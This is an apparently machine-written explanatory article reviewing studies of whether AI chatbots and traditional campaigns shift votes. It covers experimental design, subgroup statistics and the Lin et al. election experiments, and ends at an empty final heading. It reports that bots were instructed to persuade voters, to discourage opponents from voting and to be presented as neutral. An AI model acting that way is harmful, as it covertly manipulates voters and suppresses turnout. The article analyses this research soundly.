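# Can AI Persuasion Shift Votes, and Which Voters Are Most Susceptible?

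## How is persuasion measured, and what do ordinary campaigns achieve?

Political persuasion by AI is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people think of a candidate or policy, or whom they would vote for. The AI is nearly always a large language model (LLM), a system that learns from text to write messages and hold conversations. An LLM with a chat interface is a chatbot. Campaigns have long used leaflets, adverts and door-to-door canvassing, and political scientists have argued for decades over how much effect these methods have. Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can answer a voter's objections, and unlike a canvasser, it can talk to a million voters in one evening. Experiments can test whether it also changes more minds.

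Whether AI persuasion can shift votes and which voters it shifts most are separate questions, though public discussion tends to combine them. An average shift of three points could mean that every voter moved three points, or that one voter in ten moved thirty points and nobody else moved. To find out who moved, researchers have to compare the effects in different groups, which takes far more data than measuring the average. There is therefore much less evidence about which voters are susceptible than about voters in general. Susceptibility also differs from exposure, since a voter whom a chatbot would easily sway may never use one.

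### The standard experiment

*A Framework for the Study of Persuasion* (Druckman, 2022), a review of the field, defines persuasion as a deliberate and successful effort to change someone's state of mind through communication, where the person has some freedom to resist. Success is hard to establish because people's opinions of candidates change all the time, and a voter who likes a candidate more after reading a leaflet might have come to do so anyway.

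In a typical experiment, participants, usually members of a paid online panel, first rate the candidates, often on a candidate preference scale from 0 (full preference for one candidate) to 100 (full preference for the other). A computer then randomly assigns each person to receive either the message or a neutral task, such as watching a car insurance advert. Afterwards, everyone rates the candidates again. The treatment effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. If both groups start at 50, and the message group finishes at 54 and the neutral group at 51, the treatment effect is three points, not four, because the neutral group moved one point without seeing the message.

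Participants are assigned at random, so the two groups are similar, apart from chance differences, in age, party, education and everything that nobody measured. The experiment would work without the first rating, but researchers ask for it because voters differ from one another far more than any message changes them, and knowing where each person started removes most of that noise. Asking twice also makes the experiment somewhat artificial. Someone who rates a candidate, reads an argument and rates the candidate again ten minutes later may guess what the researcher hopes to see, or may stick to the first answer to avoid looking fickle. In the chatbot experiments that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's (2025) summary. It is hard to say whether knowing this raises or lowers the measured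 effect.

The choice of outcome matters as much as the design. A voter who moves from 20 to 30 on a preference scale has warmed to a candidate but still supports the rival, while a smaller move from 49 to 52 means the voter has changed sides. Vote intention, meaning whom a person says they would vote for, is closer to an actual vote, but it is still self-reported. Researchers report it in percentage points, so a rise from 40% to 43% is three percentage points. Because ballots are secret, researchers who want to measure real votes have to randomise whole precincts and compare the totals.

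Persuasion also differs from mobilisation, which means making someone who already agrees more likely to vote or act. A campaign can succeed at one and fail at the other, so evidence about turnout does not show whether people changed their minds. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) reports on an $8.9 million programme that showed social media adverts to persuadable voters in five battleground states for eight months in 2020. The adverts urged people to vote against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden. The researchers found no average change in turnout, but this leaves open whether anyone switched candidates.

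### Two bots that pull in opposite directions

Some chatbot studies instead assign one group to a chatbot that argues for one candidate and another group to a chatbot that argues for the rival, then report the gap between the groups at the end. This gap, the opposing-bots contrast, adds up movement in both directions.

An effect measured between two opposing messages can look twice as large as one measured against a neutral control. Suppose 100 stands for full preference for candidate A, and every group starts at an average of 50. People who chat about something neutral stay at 50, people who talk to a bot arguing for A finish at 53, and people who talk to a bot arguing for B finish at 47. Each bot has moved its audience three points, but the difference between their audiences is six. Now suppose people who watch an advert for A finish at 53, while people who watch a car insurance advert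 finish at 50. The advert's effect is three points, the same as each bot's, so comparing it with the six-point difference would wrongly make the chatbot seem twice as persuasive.

Halving the contrast is a reasonable correction, but it gives only the average effect of the two bots. If the bot for A had moved people up by five points and the bot for B had moved them down by one, the contrast would again be six, and half of it would describe neither bot. Researchers need a neutral group to measure each bot's effect separately. The advantage of the contrast is that, when the two bots are equally persuasive, it is twice as large as the effect of either one, so detecting it takes about a quarter as many participants.

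A similar doubling happens with vote margins. If two voters in a hundred switch from candidate B to candidate A, an even race becomes 52 to 48, so A's share rises by two percentage points and A's lead by four. Some of the best-known studies of campaign messages report the change in the lead.

### Why claims about subgroups are fragile

A moderator is a trait of the voter, such as education, that makes the treatment effect larger or smaller. To show that education is a moderator, researchers must show that the effect differs between graduates and non-graduates. A common shortcut, testing each group separately, can mislead. Suppose a message is estimated to move non-graduates by four points and graduates by two, and each estimate has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 1.5. An estimate is usually called statistically significant when it is at least about two standard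 errors from zero, so only the effect on non-graduates is significant. This doesn't show that the message works only on non-graduates, because the two-point difference between the groups has a standard error of about 2.1 and could easily be due to chance.

In an experiment with N people, half of whom are in the message group, the average rating in each group has a standard error of σ/√(N/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings, a measure of how widely people differ. The treatment effect is the difference between the two averages. Independent errors combine by their squares, so the effect has a standard error of 2σ/√N. If the sample is split equally into graduates and non-graduates, each half has N/2 people, and the effect within it has a standard error of 2√2σ/√N. Subtracting one effect from the other multiplies the error by √2, which gives 4σ/√N, twice the standard error of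 the overall effect.

The estimated difference in effect between graduates and non-graduates has twice the chance error of the average effect. Chance error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so to detect this difference as reliably as the average effect, researchers need four times as many people if the two are the same size, and sixteen times as many if the difference is half as large.

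The table gives an example in which ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points and the average effect is three points. The target is the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance threshold, which requires an effect about 2.8 times its standard error. The last column is for a case in which each person's first rating closely predicts the final one, with a correlation of 0.9.

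| What researchers want to detect | People needed with no first rating | People needed with a first rating |
|---|---|---|
| An average effect of 3 points | 3,100 | 600 |
| A gap of 3 points between two halves | 12,500 | 2,400 |
| A gap of 1.5 points between two halves | 50,000 | 9,500 |

A three-point gap here means that one half of the electorate moves 4.5 points and the other half 1.5, so one half is three times as persuadable as the other. Differences that large are probably rare. A study also needs the fewest people when the two groups are equal in size. If the group of interest is a tenth of the sample, as people over 75 might be, the study needs nearly three times as many people.

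Most surveys record a dozen or more traits, and researchers can easily test whether each one is linked to how persuadable voters are. At the 5% threshold, a trait that makes no difference still has a one-in-twenty chance of appearing to make one. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 40% with ten such traits (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 64% with twenty. Researchers can guard against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, but with twenty tests that nearly doubles the sample they need.

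Significant findings from small studies are also too large. With 3,100 people and no first rating, the standard error of the gap is about 2.1 points, so a gap must reach about 4.2 points to be significant. If the true gap is 1.5 points, the study will usually miss it, and any significant gap it finds in the right direction will be almost three times the true size or more. A subgroup finding is credible mainly when researchers named the trait before seeing the data and the result recurs in a new sample.

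In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem when they asked whether the effects of repeated exposure to partisan news add up. Their experiment began with 7,393 people and still had 4,526 in its third wave, but they concluded that a proper test would need an unrealistic number of respondents, and that a test within subgroups would need even more.

### What canvassing and mail achieve

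*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) is the usual starting point for judging any new form of persuasion. It combines 40 earlier field experiments, in which real American campaigns contacted voters, with nine original studies.

Their own studies followed the canvassers of an organisation called Working America. The organisation first recruited voters by post to an online survey, which asked dozens of questions on assorted subjects so that respondents would have little reason to connect it with a later knock at the door. Canvassers opened every visit in the same way, and only after identifying the voter did they deliver either a political pitch or an unrelated placebo message. In the political version, they asked which issue mattered most to the voter and which candidate the voter preferred, then talked through the candidates'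 records on that issue. Finally, the organisation surveyed the people who had come to the door for either script. The placebo visits showed which members of the comparison group answered the door. This matters because people who answer differ from people who do not.

The pooled estimate from the earlier experiments was 0.13 percentage points for contact in the last two months before a general election, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. That would be about one voter in 800, but Kalla and Broockman call it zero. Experiments that randomised precincts and counted actual votes averaged −0.02 points, so faulty survey answers do not explain the null result. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran another precinct experiment, with adverts that drew more than 1.1 million impressions, and again found only a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote.

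The figure of one in 800 should be used cautiously as a benchmark for chatbots. Most of its precision comes from a single mail experiment, whose interval runs from −0.48 to 0.50 points, and a conversation with a chatbot is surely closer to a canvasser's visit than to a leaflet. For personal contact alone, with the new studies included, Kalla and Broockman estimate an effect of 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66. Both zero and one point fit those data comfortably. An effect of one point would matter in a close race if a campaign could reach everyone.

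The canvassers could influence voters, but not by getting them to change sides. In the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points, measured a week after the visits. In North Carolina in 2016, its canvassers raised turnout by nearly two points in one experiment, but a separate persuasion experiment there detected no change in preferences for president or senator.

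Timing made a large difference. When campaigns contacted voters more than two months before a general election and researchers measured the result immediately, the average effect was 2.1 points, though the interval just included zero. Later measurements found no detectable effect. In Ohio in August 2016, canvassing shifted voters toward the Democratic Senate candidate by roughly six points, but the shift had disappeared by election day. Kalla and Broockman also reanalysed Doherty and Adler's experiment on leaflets in state legislative races. Leaflets sent months ahead moved support by three points at first but had no measurable effect closer to the election. The same leaflets sent late had no detectable effect even in the short run.

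Party labels seem to explain a good part of this. In ballot measure campaigns, where the choices have no party labels, the average effect was 3.2 points (interval 1.4 to 5.0). In primaries, where all the candidates belong to one party, it was 4.5 points, but the interval runs from −1.4 to 10.4 and the figure deserves less weight than it receives in the paper.

A simple model that Druckman describes helps explain why. It treats an attitude as a weighted sum, Σ vᵢwᵢ, where vᵢ is how well the voter thinks a candidate does on attribute i and wᵢ is how much that attribute counts in the voter's judgement. A message can change a v by supplying a new fact, or a w by bringing an attribute to mind. On Kalla and Broockman's account, voters in the final weeks of a general election have already heard the facts they care to keep and already have in mind every attribute that might matter, especially party,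 so a leaflet can change little.

Kalla and Broockman allow one exception. Contact close to the election can work when a candidate holds unusually unpopular positions and the opposing campaign spends heavily to find voters who would object to them. In 2016 Working America ran early experiments to find the most responsive voters, then focused on them, apparently with some success in Ohio's presidential race. Kalla and Broockman warn that these results could be flukes, and across their studies they found no subgroup that was reliably easier to persuade.

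### What adverts achieve

Most evidence on adverts comes from survey experiments, in which people are assigned an advert to watch and answer questions straight afterwards. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, repeated this kind of experiment through the 2016 presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks between March and November, they showed a new national sample of one or two thousand people either current campaign adverts or a car insurance advert. In total, they ran 59 experiments on 49 adverts, with 34,000 participants.

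On average, an advert moved a candidate's favourability by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, a small but statistically significant effect. It moved vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Attack adverts and positive adverts had about the same effect, as did adverts from candidates and from outside groups. The data showed no larger effect among independents, who are often assumed to be more persuadable, than among partisans.

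That last qualification matters because even this study estimates differences between subgroups imprecisely. The estimated gap in vote intention between independents and Republicans was 0.9 points with a standard error of 2.0, so the data cannot exclude independents moving almost five points more than Republicans. On favourability, tests did detect some variation when the researchers split viewers by party and by whether they lived in a battleground state. It is fair to say that the paper found no large differences, but not that it showed everyone responds alike.

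Coppock and colleagues also used their results to show how selective publication can mislead. Had journals published only the statistically significant experiments, readers would have seen one strongly negative result on favourability in May, two more negative results in October, and one large positive result at the end of the campaign (0.43 scale points, according to the paper's *Errata*, which correct several figures without changing any conclusions). Theorists would no doubt have offered explanations for what made each advert different. But the variation across all 59 results looks much like chance.

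*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyses a far larger archive, containing all 146 experiments that Democratic and left-leaning campaigns ran on candidate videos through the testing company Swayable in 2018 and 2020. These experiments covered 617 adverts and about half a million respondents, and because all of them were included, failures could not have been left out. Respondents watched either a campaign advert or a public service announcement, such as one on smoking, and then said on a scale from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote for a candidate. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 100.

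The average advert moved that measure by 2.3 points in 2018, by 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency, and by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. The 2018 figure is the least reliable because some surveys that year let people answer "no opinion", people who had watched the placebo did so more often, and the researchers had to exclude those answers. After allowing for chance, Hewitt and colleagues found that adverts were commonly 50% better or worse than the average in their group. The features that consultants and academics believe make adverts persuasive, such as anger, testimonials or hard facts, predicted little of this variation, and what worked in one election often failed in the next. They also report somewhat larger effects among independents than among partisans, and similar effects for men and women.

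None of these figures measures the effect of an advert on television, where viewers leave the room, forget what they saw, and see the other side's adverts an hour later. Hewitt and colleagues expect effects in the field to be much smaller, and their simulations use an estimate from earlier research that television advertising costs about $200 per net vote. At that price, $5 million buys 25,000 votes, enough to decide a very close Senate race but not to matter in a landslide. This conflicts less with Kalla and Broockman's zero than it sounds, since effects of a tenth of a point per viewer are too small for their field experiments to detect, and they say they had little evidence on television. Nickerson and Rogers (2020), in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, are more sceptical. They argue that experiments probably overstate what campaigns achieve, because researchers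 test a single message without the competing messages of a real contest, or test it before voters' party loyalties have fully taken hold.

The right baseline for a chatbot depends on how it was tested. If people used it in a paid survey and researchers measured its effect minutes later, that effect should be compared with the one or two points that an advert achieves under the same conditions. The near-zero effects found in the field are the right comparison only if a campaign put the chatbot in front of voters who were busy with other things.

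### Why little-known candidates are easier to move voters on

Early persuasive effects might vanish for two reasons. Voters may reject criticism of their own party, and do so more strongly as election day approaches. Or they may learn enough about the candidates that each additional fact has less effect. Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?*, tested these explanations with four survey experiments on 113,742 people during the 2020 presidential race. Voters knew much less about Biden than about Trump, who had been in the news every day for four years. If party loyalty alone explained the pattern, voters should have resisted messages about either man equally.

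In an experiment Kalla described in an interview with Grossmann (2022), *When Information About Candidates Persuades Voters*, participants read messages for or against Biden or Trump, or no message, and then said how they would vote. Both favourable and unfavourable messages about Biden shifted the vote margin by about four points, while messages about Trump shifted it by about one and a half. Each voter who switches candidates changes the margin by two votes, so these effects equal roughly two points and three quarters of a point of vote share. The smaller effect is very close to what Hewitt and colleagues found for presidential adverts in the same election year.

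Specific messages worked better than vague ones. The three strongest messages in Biden's favour concerned his record on epidemics, his history of passing laws with Republican votes, and his working-class childhood. Republicans moved toward Biden after reading favourable messages, and self-described strong Republicans moved about as much as those who only leaned Republican, which counts against the idea that partisans will not listen. Kalla conceded that the evidence comes from one election with two unusual candidates, and that the differences between messages are more trustworthy than the absolute size of their effects, because participants answered seconds after reading.

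Voters can know less about presidential nominees than political professionals assume. Slow Boring's *What's better than calling Trump weird* reported a survey of swing-state voters from the 2024 race in which half did not know that Kamala Harris opposed cutting Social Security benefits, and a third did not know that she wanted to raise taxes on corporations and the rich. Voters usually know even less about candidates for Congress or a state legislature, and most will have heard almost nothing about the average ballot measure.

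## How far can a chatbot move a voter's choice?

The most direct evidence comes from Lin, Czarnek and colleagues' *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025). In three experiments, chatbots argued for candidates in the 2024 US election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. A fourth experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure. On average, a single conversation moved Americans one or two points toward the bot's candidate, and Canadians and Poles about five. People usually quote larger figures, which measure the gap between voters who talked to bots supporting opposing candidates.

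### How the experiments worked

For the US experiment, the researchers recruited 2,306 people through two online survey platforms, Prolific and CloudResearch Connect. The sample had 1,063 Democrats, 874 Republicans and 369 independents. The conversations took place between 22 August and 5 September 2024, at least two months before the election, according to *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the peer review file that *Nature* published.

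Participants first rated the candidates on a scale from 0 (strong preference for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strong preference for Donald Trump). They also said whom they would vote for if the election were that day, with options for a third party, not voting, or no answer. A computer randomly assigned each person to a bot that argued for Harris or one that argued for Trump, and to a conversation about either policy or the candidates' personal qualities. Participants picked the issue or quality that mattered most to them from a list of 19 and wrote a few lines about it.

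The conversation then ran for three rounds, or roughly six minutes according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Participants typed about 30 words per message in the US, 23 in Canada and 15 in Poland.

The researchers gave the bot each person's ratings and written answers. They told it to be respectful and factual, and to begin by acknowledging the person's views. It was also supposed to encourage its candidate's supporters to vote and discourage opponents from voting. One AI program decided whether to search the web, another ran the search, and a third wrote the reply. A referee mentions OpenAI's GPT-4o model and Perplexity, an AI search service, among the systems involved.

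According to the paper's supplement, the researchers told participants in the US experiment that the survey's purpose was to see how humans and AI interact, and that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental. They explained only in the debriefing that they had instructed the bot to persuade. This conflicts with Nature Asia's report that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Most people presumably noticed within a message or two that the bot favoured one candidate, but they did not begin the conversation on their guard, as they might have with a chatbot that carried a campaign's name.

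The Canadian and Polish experiments, with 1,530 and 2,118 participants, followed the same plan with several changes. Everyone discussed policy, and the bots no longer discouraged opponents from voting. In Canada, the bots argued for Mark Carney of the Liberals or Pierre Poilievre of the Conservatives. In Poland, they argued for Rafał Trzaskowski, a centrist liberal, or Karol Nawrocki, the candidate of the right-wing Law and Justice party. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to talk to GPT, the Chinese model DeepSeek or Meta's Llama in Canada, and to GPT or DeepSeek in Poland. Some participants talked to bots with altered instructions, such as a ban on using facts. The main results come only from those who talked to the standard version, 766 in Canada and 523 in Poland, so they are less precise than results from the full samples would be.

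In the week before the November 2024 election, the Massachusetts experiment asked 501 people about a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. It was the only one of the four experiments with a neutral group, which talked to a bot arguing that cats are better than dogs. Most of the shifts were larger than ten points.

### The gap between opposing bots

For each election, the table shows the difference between people who talked to a candidate's bot and people who talked to the rival's, with a 95% confidence interval. The preference column is in points on the 0 to 100 scale. The vote columns show the percentage-point difference in how many said they would vote for the candidate.

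| Election | Candidate preference | Stated vote | Stated vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2024 | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | Harris: 3.1 (1.7 to 4.4) | Trump: 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) |
| Canada, 2025 | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | Carney: 8.4 (5.1 to 11.8) | Poilievre: 9.8 (6.7 to 12.9) |
| Poland, 2025 | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | Trzaskowski: 9.5 (4.5 to 14.4) | Nawrocki: 6.3 (2.2 to 10.3) |

Every interval excludes zero, so the conversations almost certainly changed people's answers. The evidence is strongest for candidate preference, because the researchers committed to that analysis before collecting the data. They describe the US analysis of stated votes as exploratory.

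Poland elects its president in two rounds, and the figures in the table are for the first. Participants also said how they would vote in a runoff between Trzaskowski and Nawrocki, and those gaps were wider, at 11.4 and 13.3 points. Close to half of the Polish sample had named another candidate, or nobody, for the first round. The runoff question made those people consider the choice the bots had argued about, which probably explains the difference.

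### How much each bot achieved

None of the three candidate experiments had a neutral group, so each bot's effect can be estimated only by comparing people's answers before and after the conversation. Canadian participants moved 4.6 points toward Carney after talking to a bot that supported him, and 5.2 points toward Poilievre after talking to one that supported him. Polish participants moved 5.2 points toward whichever candidate their bot supported. For the US, halving the gap between the two bots' results gives about 1.4 points per bot.

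The share of Americans who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points among those who talked to the pro-Harris bot, and Trump's share rose by 1.4 points among those who talked to the pro-Trump bot. The gaps in the table are larger because they also include the support each candidate lost among people who talked to the rival's bot. Harris's gap of 3.1 points combines her 2.1-point gain with a loss of about 0.9 points, and Trump's gap of 2.2 points combines his 1.4-point gain with a loss of about 0.8.

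The pro-Harris bot raised her support by 2.1 points but lowered Trump's by only 0.8, so more than half of her net gain must have come from people who had named neither candidate, about a tenth of the sample. Each of these estimates could be off by a point or so, but fewer people seem to have switched from one candidate to the other than the figures in the table might suggest.

In Canada, stated votes rose by 5.0 points for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre from before the conversations to after. The two intervals overlap, so we can't conclude that Poilievre's bot was better. The researchers also do not split the Carney figure by version of the bot, so it seems to include people who talked to the less persuasive version, which could not use facts.

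Before-and-after changes are weaker evidence than the gaps between groups, because answers can drift without any persuasion. If both groups drifted half a point toward Harris, the gap between them would stay the same, but the before-and-after changes would overstate the effect of her bot and understate the effect of Trump's.

Some accounts of the study overstate the US effect. AEI puts it at roughly four times that of an average political advert, but bases this on a 3.9-point shift among likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris bot. This compares opponents, who moved more than supporters, with an advert figure averaged over all viewers. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, the commentary *Nature* published alongside the paper, Vargiu and Nai (2025) write that a conversation raised support for a candidate by two to three points on the 100-point scale. That is about the difference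 between the effects of the two bots, which pushed in opposite directions, so it is about double the effect of either one.

A fairer comparison is between the 1.4 points per bot and the 0.8 points that Hewitt and colleagues found for presidential adverts in 2020, although the two studies used different scales. The chatbot's effect was larger, but less than double, and the conversation took six minutes. Averaged over the two bots, the US conversations changed a candidate's lead by about 2.6 points, which lies between the effects on the lead that Broockman and Kalla found in 2020 for written messages about Trump and about Joe Biden. By that standard, the US result is ordinary for a survey experiment on a presidential race. The chatbot researchers conceded to a referee that their effects were "not that much larger" than those of traditional adverts, particularly in the US.

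The Canadian and Polish results are harder to dismiss because a five-point shift from one conversation is several times what adverts usually achieve in surveys.

### Why Americans moved less

The US experiment used random assignment to test only one possible reason for its smaller effect, the topic of conversation. Half of the American conversations were about the candidates' personal qualities, while all of the Canadian and Polish ones were about policy. The supplement's regression results imply a gap between the bots of about 3.8 points for policy conversations and 1.9 for conversations about personal qualities. This difference is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance when the researchers exclude 65 people who failed an attention check. They also did not find it in stated votes. Even if the difference is real, it explains little of the smaller US effect, since 3.8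 points is still far below the ten points in Canada and Poland.

The choice of LLM does not seem to be the reason either. The GPT bots produced gaps of 11.0 points in Canada and 7.6 in Poland, and the US bot apparently used a GPT model too, though perhaps an older version. The researchers found no significant differences between LLMs, but their comparisons were imprecise. In Poland, the gap was 3.7 points wider with DeepSeek than with GPT, with an interval of −2.5 to 10.0.

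In the peer review file, the researchers offer three more explanations, none of which they tested. The most plausible is that Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris, so the bots had little new to tell them. This fits Broockman and Kalla's finding that messages about the less familiar candidate moved voters more. It also fits the Massachusetts results, in which Americans shifted substantially on a question that had received much less attention. But that experiment used different instructions and asked about a policy instead of a person, so the comparison is imperfect.

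The number of parties may also matter, because when voters have several to choose from, more of them may be only loosely attached to either leading candidate. About a fifth of the Canadian sample named neither main party when asked how they would vote, roughly twice the American share, and the Polish share was far higher. These figures are consistent with that explanation, but the three countries differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

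The third explanation is that the US bots undermined their own case. When a bot talked to an opponent, it had to win that person over and discourage them from voting. In one sample message, the bot set out to explain why Trump suited the reader's concerns and why the reader's vote might make little difference. The researchers had expected this combination to be as effective as possible, but later wrote that it may have been counterproductive. Every opponent in the US experiment talked to a bot with these instructions, so there is no comparison group.

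One referee raised political polarisation as a possible reason for the small effect. Many Americans began at 0 or 100, and someone who already gives Trump 100 cannot move further toward him. This must have reduced the average effect, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris bot had plenty of room to move toward Harris and moved only 3.9 points.

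### Objections to the analysis

A referee complained that the researchers had run dozens of statistical tests, some of which would look significant by chance. The researchers first replied that they had only a few main analyses and had specified them in advance. In the next round of review, they added a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The main findings remained significant, but a secondary comparison between strong supporters and strong opponents of the Massachusetts measure did not, and they removed their discussion of it.

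The same referee worried that the results depended on carefully written instructions. In reply, the researchers pointed to a version of the Polish bot that they had told to persuade, with no advice on how to do it. The gap was about 8.1 points with this version and 9.9 with the standard one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two versions argued in much the same way, except that the standard bot told more stories. If this holds generally, a campaign would need no special skill in writing instructions, though the data do not rule out that basic instructions shrink the gap by as much as six points.

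The researchers let people discuss the issue they cared about most because they expected this to produce the largest effects. They now accept that this choice may have reduced the effects instead, since people may already know most of the arguments on that issue.

### Would other voters respond in the same way?

Everyone in these experiments had joined a survey panel and agreed to take part. As one referee pointed out, people willing to talk to a chatbot for several minutes may be more open to new arguments than people who are not. The samples also were not representative of the electorates; for example, 61% of the Canadian participants leaned toward Carney.

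The researchers replied that other scholars widely use the same panels, and that the effect had appeared in three countries. The results from Canada and Poland show that the effect isn't limited to Americans, but they don't answer the objection, because those participants were volunteers too. In the end, the researchers largely accepted the objection and added a passage to the paper. It says that people who sign up for such studies may show larger effects, and that getting voters, especially supporters of the other side, to talk to a campaign's chatbot at all would be a major challenge.

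The effect did not seem to come mostly from regular chatbot users. In Canada, frequent LLM users moved somewhat more than others, but the difference was not statistically significant, and in Poland there was hardly any difference.

The other worry was that people who disliked the conversation might have left before the end. About 6% of the Americans, 10% of the Canadians and 11% of the Poles dropped out, and the rates did not differ significantly between the opposing bots. Even if none of these people would have moved at all, the gaps in candidate preference would shrink only to about 2.7 points in the US, 9.1 in Canada and 8.9 in Poland. Dropout is therefore a minor problem, but it is still unknown how the much larger number of people who never join such studies would respond.

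### Were participants trying to please the researchers?

Participants could easily have guessed which way their second rating was supposed to move, and some may have changed it to match. Using opposing bots makes this problem worse, because the two groups would shift their ratings in opposite directions, widening the gap between them. None of the referees raised this objection by name. The closest comment came from an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, who noted that people who know they are in an experiment with a chatbot are not in the same position as voters in a campaign.

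Describing the AI as neutral gave participants no hint of what the researchers expected, but the bot's first message would have given them one. Other results give better reasons to doubt that politeness explains the effect. The US participants also rated their feelings toward Democrats and Republicans before and after the conversation. Which bot they talked to made little or no difference to those ratings. The gap was zero for Democrats and 0.3 points for Republicans, with intervals extending about a point either side. Participants who wanted to give the researchers the result they expected might well have reported warmer feelings toward the party as well as the candidate, though they may have thought that only the question about the candidates mattered.

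The bots that could not use facts provide a stronger test of whether participants were just trying to please the researchers. These bots argued for the same candidates and made their purpose just as obvious, but they moved people less than half as far. If participants had only wanted to please, the quality of the argument should have mattered little. Still, people may be more willing to go along with a researcher's wishes when they have heard a reason that sounds respectable.

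The whole gap in the US was 2.9 points, so politeness could account for at most that much there. For it to account for most of the ten-point gaps elsewhere, Canadians and Poles would have to be far more obliging than Americans, or people would have to find it much easier to feign a change of mind about Carney than about Trump. The second is possible, since strong opinions are harder to misreport. The desire to please probably inflates the figures somewhat but isn't their main cause. The researchers could have measured its effect by telling a randomly chosen group of participants the expected result, but none of the experiments did this.

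### Does a changed answer mean a changed vote?

One referee asked how many participants had switched candidates rather than moved slightly along the preference scale. Vargiu and Nai, who also refereed the paper, objected that a score of 50 could mean that someone likes both candidates, dislikes both, or doesn't care, and that a scale setting one candidate against the other might exaggerate the effect. The researchers answered both points by citing the question about votes, which offered several options and produced similar shifts in answers. They did not report how many people crossed the midpoint of the scale.

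People may not vote the way they say they will, and nobody checked how the participants voted. For ethical reasons, the researchers told participants about the persuasion before election day to avoid affecting the real result. That choice is easy to defend, but it means the experiments could never have shown an effect on votes cast.

The US findings differ less from earlier research than David Rand, one of the senior authors, implied when he told Scientific American that the findings go against the usual view that political minds are very hard to change. The American conversations took place at least two months before the election, and the researchers measured the effect immediately. Under those conditions, ordinary campaign contact in Kalla and Broockman's data initially had about as large an effect as the US chatbots had on stated votes. Both effects faded, and about a third of the chatbots'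 effect remained after roughly six weeks. None of the participants had to weigh the bot's arguments against a reply from the other side.

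## Is AI more persuasive than human campaigners, and why?

Everyone in the candidate experiments talked to a chatbot, so the results cannot show whether a human campaigner would have done better. In the newest experiments that assign some people to an AI and others to a human, the AI is usually more persuasive. It has beaten champion debaters and professional fundraisers in typed conversations about policy, apparently because it can give people far more information than a human can type. But voters may respond differently when the subject is a candidate they already know.

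### Early studies found a tie

Until 2025, the evidence suggested that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared LLMs directly with people, with 17,422 participants in total. The LLMs were more persuasive by an average of 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 30 points, that is a lead of about half a point, with an interval from one and a half points behind to nearly three points ahead. Huang and Wang's older review of 121 experiments, as summarised in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, also found AI and humans equally effective at changing attitudes.

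We can learn little about current chatbots from this average. Seven of the twelve results that Hölbling and colleagues combined came from single written messages rather than conversations, and five came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were old by the time the search for studies ended in May 2025. Nearly half of the participants were in one study, which compared a Claude model with human campaign adverts. The results also varied much more than chance would explain. After adjusting for the model and the subject, Hölbling and colleagues found that AI did better against humans in conversations than in single messages, but this is weak evidence because the analysis made five adjustments with only twelve results.

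### A chatbot against a campaign video

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people in two experiments. In August 2025, some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges. Others chatted with a bot that argued for the same policy, and a third group watched an unrelated video. The human advocate raised the share who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3.

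In the same experiment, chatbots argued against a $15 minimum wage and moved 13.6% of participants into opposition, net of the comparison group. A technical fault left the human video blank, so the researchers used a result from an earlier study of a campaign advert, reweighted to match their new participants. The human effect was 5.9 points with this adjustment and 9.7 without it, so the adjustment roughly doubles the chatbots' lead on this issue.

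The immigration result is more solid, but the chatbots and the human persuader also used different formats. A typical chatbot wrote 614 words over seven turns, while a one-minute video has room for perhaps 150. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had the same LLM persuade some people in conversation and others with a 200-word message. The messages moved opinion by six or seven points, and the conversations moved it by about three points more, making them roughly 50% more persuasive. The chatbots' lead over the human video was also about 50%, so the difference in format alone could account for all of it.

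Some chatbots were more persuasive than others. In a second experiment, in November 2025, Chen and colleagues had each chatbot argue against the participant's existing view. Relative to a comparison group, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the minds of 18.7% of people, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%. An earlier Claude model had also come first in August, when Grok came last on immigration and close to last on the minimum wage.

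### Chatbots against skilled persuaders

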